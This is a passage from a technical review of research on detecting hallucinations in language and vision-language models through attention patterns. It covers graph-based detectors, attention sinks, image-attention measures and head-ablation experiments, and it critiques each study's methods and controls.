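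PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, rates a node as important if other important nodes point to it. Guo and colleagues conclude that right answers come from deeper processing that draws on the evidence more evenly, while wrong answers depend on a few dominant tokens. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 3 8B.

These six results are not independent evidence. A graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ arrows has an average degree of $2E/V$ and a density of $E/(V(V-1))$, so the density is the average degree divided by $2(V-1)$. The share of disconnected triads also falls almost automatically as density rises. The longest path can grow simply because the reasoning is longer. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would help to rule out this explanation, but the paper does not report such a comparison.

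To detect errors, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network on 500 of the graphs from each dataset and tested it on the other 500. Its accuracy was on average 11.53% higher than that of asking the model whether its own answer was correct. They show the accuracies only in a chart, and do not say whether the 11.53% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. They also do not compare the detector with answer length or with simpler detectors based on attention. The result shows that the graphs contain information about errors, but not that using their structure is the best way to detect them.

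### Wrong answers and neglect of the question

Guo and colleagues examined 667 MuSiQue questions for which the prompt held both useful and distracting passages. They divided the tokens into question tokens, answer tokens that came from the passages, and answer tokens that the model supplied itself. When the model was right, a larger share of the contributions ran between question tokens, especially in the first eight layers, while wrong answers had a larger share running from the question to answer tokens taken from the passages.

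They interpret this as neglect of the question, in which the model forms only a weak representation of what the user wants and then picks text that superficially matches it. In one of their examples, the model had to name the character played in the film *Country Strong* by the singer who performed "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line. It identified the singer as Tim McGraw but answered with his name instead of the character's.

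The example fits the account well, but the contributions are more ambiguous. An arrow from the question to a copied answer token means that the question contributed to that token, so more of these arrows could equally mean that the question had more influence on the wrong answer. The totals also add up all pairs of tokens, so an answer with more copied words can have more of these arrows. And because the method holds attention fixed, the totals omit any effect the question had on which passage the model attended to.

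Guo and colleagues therefore tested the account by changing the attention weights while the model wrote its answers. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5 and attention to the passages by 0.5. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention "from question tokens to internally generated tokens" by 1.5. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. The 9% improvement that the paper reports is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 5.1 percentage points. With the changed weights, the model named Tim McGraw's character correctly.

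This is better evidence than the graphs alone, because the researchers predicted the direction of the effect and then produced it. However, they used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and to test the remedy, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. They also did not test the changes separately. Halving attention to passages that contain distractions might help for reasons unrelated to the question, and a similar change to randomly chosen tokens would have been a useful control.

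The third weakness is that it is unclear which attention weights the experiment changed in the higher layers, if any. Question tokens come before the generated tokens and cannot attend to them, so their attention weights on those tokens are zero, and multiplying them by 1.5 does nothing. The change has an effect only if the paper's arrow shows the flow of information, in which case generated tokens would attend more to the question. But the instruction for the passages uses the arrow in the opposite sense.

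### Links between the answer and the prompt

Most prompts come without triples or a known path, and attribution graphs require a trained transcoder for every layer. Several groups have instead looked for unusual shapes in the attention map. They treat each token as a node and each attention weight as a link, without marking any entities.

One such method is TOHA, which Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, designed for answers that should come from supplied text. It measures how loosely the response is attached to the prompt. In each head, the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, and the distance between any two prompt tokens is set to zero. TOHA then finds the set of links with the smallest total distance that connects every response token to the prompt, either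 directly or through other response tokens. This set is called a minimum spanning forest. If $F$ is the forest and $R$ the set of response tokens, the divergence per token is

$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in F}(1-\alpha_{i,j})$$

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to a word in the passage. The second gives 0.6 to the first response token and at most 0.2 to any prompt token. The shortest links have distances of 0.3 and 0.4, so the divergence is 0.7/2 = 0.35. The second token counts as attached to the prompt through the first, even though it hardly attends to it directly.

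TOHA uses a small set of labeled responses to choose up to ten heads in which the divergence of hallucinated responses most exceeds that of grounded ones, and averages the divergence over those heads. With Mistral 7B, its AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on CoQA, two datasets of questions about a passage. It was 0.76 on the longer answers of MS MARCO, but only 0.66 and 0.60 on two sets of news summaries. When Bazarova and colleagues kept the distances within the prompt instead of setting them to zero, the AUROC on MS MARCO fell below 0.4 for both models they tested.

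Many of the chosen heads are among the model's strongest copying heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of a pattern and repeat what followed it. This helps to explain why the method works. When such a head finds nothing to copy, it tends to attend to the first token, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this more often in hallucinated responses. They could also do without labeled data by using the four strongest copying heads. On CoQA with Llama 2 7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.90 for the full method. With Mistral 7B, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.77.

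This pattern does not fit the formula easily, because the first token is part of the prompt. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a year it copies from the passage, a distance of 0.1. For an invented year, it puts 0.6 on the first token, a distance of 0.4, so the invented year correctly has the higher divergence. But if the first token drew a weight of 0.95, the distance would be 0.05, and the invented year would seem better grounded than the copied one. TOHA therefore depends on heads that attend less strongly to the first token than to a word they can copy.

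A high divergence mainly shows that a response contains material the chosen heads did not link closely to the prompt. Bazarova and colleagues describe it as a measure of novelty. Novel text is suspicious when the task is to find a phrase in a passage, but an accurate summary can use new words, which may be why TOHA does worse on summaries. An answer can also be wrong without being novel, as when it copies the wrong company's founding year from the prompt.

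### Learning the pattern with a graph network

TOHA's formula fixes in advance which shapes count as suspicious. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHARM, which learns them from labeled examples. CHARM links two tokens if the attention weight between them exceeds 0.05 in at least one head, and attaches the weights from all heads to the link. Each token starts with a list of its attention weights on itself. A graph neural network then updates each token's list using the weights on its links and the lists of the tokens it attended to. After one or more rounds, the network estimates the probability that each response token belongs to a hallucinated passage.

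Frasca and colleagues proved that a network of this type can approximate the lookback ratio, so in principle CHARM can do anything that Lookback Lens does. They tested CHARM on the answers and summaries that Chuang and colleagues collected from Llama 2 7B Chat, but split the data so that no text appeared in both the training and test sets. The table gives the AUROC for individual tokens.

| Method | Answers to questions | Summaries |
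|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Internal vectors, layer 24 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Lookback ratios, tuned | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| CHARM, attention only | 0.75 | 0.75 |

CHARM's gain over the tuned lookback ratios was 0.03 on answers and 0.01 on summaries. Removing the links lowered its AUROC on summaries from 0.75 to 0.71. The links therefore carry useful information, but a simple ratio captures most of what this much more flexible network gets from them.

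Adding internal vectors made CHARM worse on both of these datasets, but raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.78 on WinoBias. In WinoBias, the model has to decide which person a pronoun refers to, and gender stereotypes can mislead it. The identity of an entity matters in this task, but the attention-only version has no access to the words. It receives only the attention weights and a mark that separates links to the prompt from links within the response.

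### Loops and eigenvalues

Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, track how the structure of attention changes from layer to layer. They average the heads in each layer and keep only the strongest links. Then they look for loops, such as three tokens all linked to one another, and record the layers where each loop appears and disappears. They hypothesize that a truthful answer has stable loops, while a hallucination has many brief ones. They use this record to classify the whole response.

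HalluZig's best version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83 on passages modeled on Wikipedia articles and 0.73 to 0.74 on news summaries. A simpler score based on the attention that tokens give themselves had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.72 on the passages and 0.54 to 0.60 on the summaries. The main results are the best of several runs with different random seeds, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Text length may also affect the number of loops. A connected graph with $V$ nodes and $E$ links has $E-V+1$ independent loops. Suppose the method keeps the strongest 10% of links between different tokens and the graph stays connected. A text of 100 tokens then has 495 links and 396 loops, while a text of 200 tokens has 1,990 links and 1,791 loops. Doubling the length more than quadruples the number of loops, whatever the text is about. Averaging the heads also lets attention sinks dominate the graph. If every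 token has a strong link to the opening marker, any link between two other tokens completes a loop.

The last of these methods, from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), summarizes each head's attention map with the largest eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix often used to study how things flow through a graph. A probe takes the eigenvalues from every head as input. On questions answered from memory, Samaga and colleagues found that the method did slightly better than HalluZig with Llama 3.1 8B (0.75 against 0.73) and slightly worse with Llama 3.2 3B (0.69 against 0.71).

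These eigenvalues turn out to have a simple meaning. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that a token cannot attend to later tokens, so all entries on one side of the matrix's diagonal are zero. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are the entries on the diagonal itself. For a text of $T$ tokens with positions counted from 0, the eigenvalue for token $i$ is

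$$\lambda_i=\frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T-1}\alpha_{u,i}-\alpha_{i,i}$$

A token's eigenvalue is the average attention that the token receives, minus the attention it gives itself. The first term is the usual measure of an attention sink. The first token always gives itself an attention weight of 1, so its eigenvalue can't exceed zero, and any positive eigenvalue must come from a sink later in the text.

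### What an unusual shape says about a missed entity

Binkowski and colleagues then tested whether sinks alone were enough to detect hallucinations. Their method, SinkProbe, feeds the highest sink scores from each head to a logistic regression, without recording which tokens they came from. They compared it with the other measures, using the same type of classifier for each. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral Nemo on two of their seven datasets: TriviaQA, which calls for answers from memory, and SQuAD 2.0, which tests reading comprehension.

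| Measure | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| TOHA's divergence | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Sink scores | 0.88 | 0.79 |

SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, though often by less than 0.02. The four measures are based on different ideas about what goes wrong in a hallucination, yet they performed almost equally well. The simplest explanation is that they all largely detect how strongly attention concentrates on a few tokens.

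On TriviaQA, too, a detector can evidently find errors without any information about which entity received the attention. Researchers designed the lookback ratio and TOHA's divergence to test whether an answer draws on supplied text, but both work well on TriviaQA without such text. They could still be measuring attention to the names in the question. But sink scores do at least as well, and a sink score would not change if the attention had gone to an equally strong sink on a different word at the same position.

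An unusual shape is therefore a reason to check an answer, and CHARM can narrow the check to particular words. The shape does not show whether the model gave too little attention to an entity, or which entity that was. Attention may have concentrated on sinks because the model had stored nothing about the person in the question, because the passage did not contain the answer, or because that point in the sentence required no information from the prompt.

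These methods discard the labels on the nodes, so they can also miss an answer that gives Alder's founding year when the user asked about Birch. Without the labels, the attention graph for that answer could be identical to the graph for a correct answer about Alder.

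## Cases where attention is in the right place and the answer is wrong

Anyone can see whether a model's attention falls on the object in a photograph that a question is about, which isn't possible with an unlabeled attention graph. Three 2026 studies of models that answer questions about images argue that attention can be strong or well focused while the answer is wrong. Two other studies, partly on the same model, found that attention tends to scatter when the model names something that isn't in the picture.

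Such a model divides the picture into a grid of square patches, and an image encoder turns each patch into a vector. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format of word vectors, and the language model receives them as tokens along with the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023 that all five studies used, has 576 image tokens in a 24 × 24 grid.

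### Strong attention at the layer that gives the wrong answer

Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wasn't, but the model answered "Yes" with a probability of 0.58. To find out when the model settled on this answer, they used the logit lens, which reads next-word probabilities from intermediate vectors, as in *ReDeEP*. "Yes" overtook "No" in the intermediate layers and stayed ahead in nearly all later ones. Attention mass on the image was high while this happened and peaked at the layer that produced the wrong word. A detector that flags weak attention to the image would have missed this error.

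Cao and colleagues propose measuring how abruptly attention changes from one patch to the next. They arrange each head's weights on the image in a grid, $A^{(l,h)}$, and compute the Laplacian energy of layer $l$ with $H$ heads:

$$E^{(l)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left\lVert K*A^{(l,h)}\right\rVert_F,\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-4&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

At each patch, $K*A$ adds the weights of the four adjacent patches and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. The result is zero where a patch's weight equals the average of its neighbors' weights. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared results.

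Suppose a head puts a total weight of 0.4 on the image, away from the edges in the first three cases.

| Where the weight goes | Laplacian energy |
|---|---|
| One patch | 1.79 |
| Four patches far apart, 0.1 each | 0.89 |
| A block of 2 × 2 patches, 0.1 each | 0.49 |
| All 576 patches evenly | 0.01 |

Cao and colleagues interpret high energy as fragmented attention and low energy as coherent attention to one region. The two middle rows fit this interpretation, but the other two don't, since the sharpest possible focus has the highest energy and attention to everything has the lowest. Energy also doubles if all the weights double, so a layer can have low energy because it hardly attends to the image. They acknowledge in the appendix that the score combines the shape and amount of attention.

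In the cricket example, energy peaked at an intermediate layer where "Yes" had begun to rise. It was lowest at a deeper layer, the only one where "No" again ranked above "Yes". Among wrong answers on part of MME, a set of yes/no questions about images, the layer with the most attention mass on the image favored the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases, while the layer with the lowest energy did so in 43%.

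The 43% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a layer that chose at random would be right half the time on a yes/no question. The sample contains only questions that the model got wrong, so any layer that already agrees with the final answer scores zero. The two figures may therefore show only that the model's final answer is usually already fixed at the first of the two layers but not at the second. Showing that the low-energy layer tends toward the correct answer would also require its accuracy on questions that the model answered correctly.

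A test on image captions gives better support. The method uses the logit lens to read the prediction at the highest-energy layer, subtracts a fraction of it from the model's final prediction, and adds a little of the prediction at the lowest-energy layer. This reduced the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object from 50.0% to 40.6%. Choosing the layers by attention mass reduced it only to 48.0%, and choosing them by entropy to 45.6%. However, using layer 20 every time gave 45.4%, so about half the improvement didn't require any measure of attention.

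### A sharp focus and a wrong answer

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether focused attention predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5 7B, Google's PaliGemma 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL 7B. They pooled 3,090 samples: 1,000 questions about whether an object is present, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions about counting and spatial relations.

Two measures were used for how focused the attention was. Spatial entropy is low when a few patches receive most of the attention. The cluster count is the number of separate groups formed by the most attended patches, not counting the largest group. Neither measure was related to correctness. The correlation was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the cluster count (−0.034 to 0.036). By comparison, agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question had a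 correlation of 0.429 with correctness.

Mann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog in a red collar on a surfboard. When asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered "No". Its attention had a single focus and an entropy of 0.321, among the lowest 15% in the dataset. Under the logit lens, the probability of "Yes" rose in the first ten layers and fell sharply by layer 14. They conclude that the model attended to the dog but failed to connect the idea of a collar with the image.

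The example is weaker than it looks. If the entropy of 0.321 was calculated with natural logarithms and weights that sum to 1 over the image, the attention was spread over the equivalent of about 1.4 patches. A dog normally covers many more, so one patch may have been acting as an attention sink. Even if the model attended to the dog, it may not have attended to the collar. The model also gave "No" a probability of only 54.6%, so its low confidence would have been a warning even though its attention was focused.

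In another of their cases, a model attended only to a chair and still answered "No" when asked whether there was a chair. In a third case, the picture showed three baseball players and the attention formed three clusters, but the model answered "Four" with 92% probability.

Mann and colleagues report that 15% of wrong answers came with low entropy and attention clustered on the relevant objects, while 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention. Scattered attention can be appropriate for a question such as whether it's a rainy day. To judge how well attention indicates correctness, we also need the percentages of correct answers with well-placed attention and of wrong answers with scattered attention. Well-placed attention would be useless as a sign of correctness if it also accompanied only 15% of correct answers, but quite a good sign if it accompanied 60%.

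The near-zero correlations don't settle this, because neither entropy nor the cluster count records which object received the attention. A map focused on the surfboard could get the same scores as one focused on the collar. Mixing kinds of questions could also hide a relationship, since a counting question may need several clusters while a question about one object may need only one. But even among questions about whether an object was present, the two measures had an AUROC of 0.50 for each model.

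More detailed attention data predicted errors better than the two simple measures. For LLaVA, a neural network that received the average weight on every patch in every layer had an AUROC of 0.725. The network could have learned to recognize types of questions, but its result shows that attention maps contain information about errors that the simple measures miss. The attended patches also affected the answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. Masking any 30% of the picture might cause some of this loss, so masking random patches would provide a useful baseline.

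### Hiding what the model attended to

In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used masking to find out what hallucinated objects depend on. They had LLaVA-1.5 7B describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects. They then separated real objects from hallucinated ones using CHAIR, a standard procedure that compares the objects named in a caption with the labels.

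Attention to the image was strongest in layers 20 to 27 when the model named an object. The average amount of attention in those layers did not differ systematically between real and hallucinated objects, but the contents of the attended patches were different. When the model correctly named a suitcase, the logit lens translated the most attended patches into word fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it named a cell phone that wasn't there, it had attended to a blurry patch on the ground that didn't translate into "cell phone".

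For each hallucinated object, Wang and colleagues masked the most attended patches and had the model describe the picture again. About two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared and a third persisted. The researchers attribute the first group to ambiguous parts of the picture, such as a round, ceramic-looking area that the model called a bowl. They attribute the second group to expectation, as when a model describing a kitchen mentions a microwave because kitchens usually have one. When the researchers hid the patches it had attended to, the model attended to others and mentioned the microwave again. The new patches often translated into objects that were in the picture. The researchers suggest that the model routinely attends to some part of the picture before it names an object, even when the name comes from the context.

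The division into two causes is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully separate them. Hiding a stove could remove the clue that led the model to predict a microwave, and the error would then count as visual. A hallucination caused by an ambiguous shape could persist if part of the shape remained visible outside the masked patches. The ratio therefore depends on how many patches are masked. A hallucinated object might also disappear just because the second caption developed differently. Masking random patches would help measure how often this happens.

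### Why other studies find scattered attention

*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also used 500 COCO photographs, with LLaVA-1.5 7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat. In its examples, attention concentrated on the relevant region when the model named a real object and scattered when it named a hallucinated one. Within a caption, the attention maps of two hallucinated objects resembled each other more than those of two real objects did.

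They use this resemblance to detect hallucinations. After the model finishes a caption, they add "There is also" to make it name another object, which is likely to be a hallucination. They then compare that object's attention map with the map for each object in the caption. The table gives the AUROC of this similarity score, of the image's share of total attention, and of the object's position in the caption.

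| Model | Image's share of attention | Position in the caption | Similarity of attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

For LLaVA, the amount of attention predicted hallucination no better than guessing, as Wang and colleagues also found. The similarity score did much better, but it doesn't measure scattering directly, since two maps can be similar because both are evenly spread or because both focus on the same patch. The comparison object also comes at the end of the caption, so its map may resemble those of other late objects, which are more often hallucinated. Position alone can't explain the result, because similarity had a higher AUROC than position in all three models.

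*Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the spread of attention more directly, mainly in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The model's attention was concentrated on a computer when it correctly named the computer, but spread across the picture when it named a potted plant that wasn't there. On average, attention entropy was higher for hallucinated words (p < 0.01). Hallucinations were also more frequent when the attention heads differed in where they attended.

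Their entropy mixes spread with amount, because the weights on the image don't sum to 1. If the image receives a total mass of $m$, and $p$ gives each patch's share of that mass, the entropy is

$$D=m\,H(p)-m\log m$$

where $H(p)$ is the ordinary entropy of the shares. If attention is spread evenly over 576 patches, $D$ is 1.59 for a mass of 0.2 and 0.87 for a mass of 0.1, although the spread is the same. A higher value can therefore mean more attention to the image instead of more scattered attention. That is probably not the explanation here, because Li and colleagues also found that hallucinations were more common among the 30% of words with the least attention mass on the image. Less mass would normally lower the entropy.

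The studies disagree less about the amount of attention than it seems. Li and colleagues averaged it over all layers, while Wang and colleagues compared only layers 20 to 27. Wang and colleagues' comparison of detectors suggests that earlier layers differ. SVAR, a detector that uses the amount of attention in layers 5 to 18, reached an F1 of 0.68 (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinations found). In their caption tests, 20.4% of the objects LLaVA named were hallucinated. If the detector test had the same proportion, flagging every object would give an F1 of only 0.34, so the amount of attention in those layers would be informative.

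Attention mass on the image falls as the caption grows, and hallucinations tend to come late in the caption. Low mass may therefore partly reflect a word's late position. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position would show how much they differ in attention mass once position is accounted for.

The disagreement about spread is harder to resolve. Wang and colleagues show hallucinated objects with focused attention, but their overall comparison measures only the amount of attention, not its spread. A few focused maps are compatible with the higher average entropy that Li and colleagues found for hallucinated words, especially since those entropy values formed two peaks. One peak might come from words based on a specific misleading patch and the other from words with no particular source in the image. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing the peaks with the results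 of masking.

The type of task probably explains why Mann and colleagues found no relationship. A hallucinated object in a caption, unlike a real one, has no location in the picture, so scattered attention is a natural sign of hallucination. But when a model is asked about the dog's collar, the collar is in the picture whether the model answers "Yes" or "No". If the question is about an absent object, the model has no right place to look and may have to search the whole picture to answer "No" correctly.

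Measuring where attention falls would be the most direct test, but the five studies measure this least. They mainly compare the amount or shape of attention, and the evidence that it fell on the right object comes largely from selected examples. A better test would use questions about objects with known outlines, measure the attention mass inside each outline, and compare right and wrong answers to the same type of question.

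### Misreading and expectation

Checking attention can miss two kinds of error. In the first, the model attends to the evidence but misreads it. The chair and the baseball players are the clearest examples. Relations are especially hard to check, because attention to both the bat and the batter would not show whether the model had correctly identified which was on top. In the second, the model attends to something in the picture but answers with what usually appears in such a scene. It can attend to the image as much when it invents a microwave as when it describes a real one.

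Checking what the attended patches contain can catch some of these errors. Wang and colleagues flagged an object if none of its most attended patches translated into a word with a similar meaning. This gave an F1 of 0.79, against 0.68 for SVAR. The method suits captions, where the model names an object that can be compared with the patches. It would not detect the error about the chair unless it also took the question into account, because a patch that translates into "chair" neither matches nor contradicts the word "No" by itself.

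### What applies to text

A language model can also attend to the right words in text and still answer wrongly, because it handles image tokens and word tokens with the same attention mechanism, and later layers determine what it does with the copied content. Yuksekgonul and colleagues saw text models attend to a required entity and still give a wrong answer, and Sun and colleagues argued in *ReDeEP* that memory can override a passage the model has attended to. For example, a model could attend to "Birch" and "2001" and still answer "No" when asked whether Birch was founded after 2000.

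Blurry image patches are only an analogy for ambiguous text. The token "2001" is the same wherever it appears, so ambiguity in text is about meaning, such as when a sentence could refer to either of two people named Jordan. Image models can also lose details in the encoder or projector, before the language model processes the picture. Text prompts don't go through these steps, so some misreading in image models may have no equivalent in text.

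Laplacian energy depends on the layout of a picture, where adjacent patches often show the same object, whereas adjacent words can refer to different things. Cao and colleagues tested a version that treats the patches as a single line, which reduced the share of captions with hallucinations to 40.8%, almost as low as the grid version's 40.6%. But most neighbors in that line are also neighbors in the picture, so the result doesn't show that the measure would work on sentences.

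The frequencies are the least likely to hold for other models or tasks. The 2 to 1 ratio comes from one 2023 model captioning photographs, and Mann and colleagues note that larger models might show a closer link between attention and truth.

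## Experiments that change attention or what drives it

To test whether weak attention to an entity causes an error or merely accompanies it, which comparing right and wrong answers can't show, researchers can change the attention, or the internal signals that control it, and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments show that a model relies on particular attention heads to copy facts from a prompt, and that disabling those heads causes hallucinations. But when a model answers from memory about a name it doesn't recognize, the weak attention results at least partly from not recognizing the name, and more attention would probably not supply the missing fact.

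### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains a model's output before today's language models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied small networks that classify texts or answer questions about them. Each network reads the text in both directions (a design called a BiLSTM) and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive, the prediction is

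$$\hat{y}=\sigma\left(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\right)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$ and $\theta$ contains the parameters of the final layer.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word. With a BiLSTM, the rank correlation was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for posts about hockey or baseball. It rose to about 0.65 on both with a simple network that processes each word separately, probably because a BiLSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it.

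They also reasoned that different weights should produce a different prediction. To test this, they shuffled the weights on each text 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste" in "what a waste of time" and gave a score of 0.01. Jain and Wallace found weights that favored the word "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

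For example, suppose $\theta\cdot h_t$ in the formula is −4.6 for both "waste" and "was", because the vector for "was" also reflects the negative tone of the review. The network then gives a score of $\sigma(-4.6)$, or about 0.01, whether it puts all its attention on "waste" or on "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights it would never produce are not an equally good account of how it reached its prediction. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, which is much easier than finding one network that attends differently across a whole dataset. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

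Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether all the tasks needed attention. When they gave every word the same attention weight, the F1 for news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so shuffling the weights unsurprisingly has little effect on that task. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, the F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

They then tested whether the learned weights contained useful information. They trained a simpler network that could not combine information from neighboring words and made it use weights from different sources. The alternative weights came from a BiLSTM they had trained to attend differently from the original. The table gives the simpler network's F1.

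| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they were not arbitrary. On the fourth, anemia, the alternatives did just as well.

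The two studies are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a map of attention weights doesn't prove that a highlighted word was responsible for the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can still indicate which words matter. A hallucination detector needs only the second finding, because it can work whether or not attention causes the errors. But neither study tested whether reducing attention to a necessary word makes a model answer wrongly. The closest result is an exception noted by Jain and Wallace, whose network often changed its prediction that a patient had diabetes when the attention weights were changed. They suggest that a few words in the record were decisive, as a name often is in a factual question.

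*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues for avoiding the dispute. It recommends saliency methods for finding which input words were most important for a prediction, because researchers designed them for that purpose. For example, one could test whether an answer depends on "Hemingway" by removing the name and measuring how much the answer's probability changes. This measures dependence more directly than attention does, but it can't show that the answer is right, because the errors based on misleading associations that Cheang and colleagues found also depend on the name.

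### Blocking attention to the subject

Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout to test how much recalling a fact depends on attention to its subject. They blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens in every head across a window of neighboring layers (9 of 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of 28 in GPT-J), then moved the window through the network to see where blocking had the most effect.

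Blocking attention to the subject, such as "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers caused the fall of up to 60% mentioned earlier. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", reduced the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. These reductions are relative, so a 60% fall would take a probability of 0.5 to 0.2, and the correct answer could still be the most likely one.

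Blocking one token raises the weights on the others. In the "LeBron James plays" example, blocking the name raises the weight on the opening marker from 0.644 to 0.881 and the weight on "plays" from 0.087 to 0.119. The experiment therefore imitates the pattern in which attention shifts from a name to the sink. The extra weight on the marker probably does little harm because the marker has little content to copy, but extra weight on an ordinary word could change the answer for reasons unrelated to the missing name.

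Because the models had answered every query correctly, the experiment doesn't show that too little attention causes wrong answers. Cutting off all attention across several layers is also a much larger change than the differences detectors are meant to measure. If the attention weight on a name fell from 0.12 to 0.06, the model might still get enough information from it to answer correctly.

When Cheang and colleagues applied the same kind of blocking to wrong answers, most errors depended little on the name. The model may have failed to use the name, or it may have stored little information about the named entity.

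### Disabling the heads that copy from the prompt

The evidence that attention can cause errors is stronger for facts in the prompt. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy facts from a long text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated document. In one example, the sentence says that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The model cannot know this answer from training, so it has to get it from the prompt.

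A head copies a token if the token it attends to most is in the hidden sentence and is also the token that the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), on optimizing these heads for long prompts, uses the same criterion. The score depends only on which token gets the most attention. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.4 on the correct word, it doesn't count as copying, even though it may contribute much of the answer.

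Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, with documents of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained on longer texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test. Chat training and training on longer texts left the pattern of scores mostly unchanged, with correlations above 0.8 between a base model and its variants. Between different model families, the correlation was below 0.1.

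The researchers then disabled the strongest retrieval heads and tested the models on new hidden sentences. With 50 heads disabled, or about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the test, while disabling 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. At first, the models gave incomplete answers, such as one that mentioned the sandwich but not Dolores Park. As the researchers disabled more of the strongest heads, the models increasingly invented answers, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

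The same thing happened with more realistic questions, which GPT-4 wrote about paragraphs from recent news articles that Mistral 7B Instruct was unlikely to have seen in training. Disabling retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. Disabling either kind of head had little effect when the model answered from memory without writing out its reasoning. When the model reasoned in steps, disabling retrieval heads made its answers substantially worse, apparently because it could no longer refer back to important details in the question.

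These results show that particular heads are necessary for copying facts from a prompt and that the model can invent an answer without them. But disabling a head removes everything it contributes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of where the head attends. Random heads are also a weak control if many of them normally attend to the sink and contribute little. A better control would be to disable other heads with equally large outputs in the same layers.

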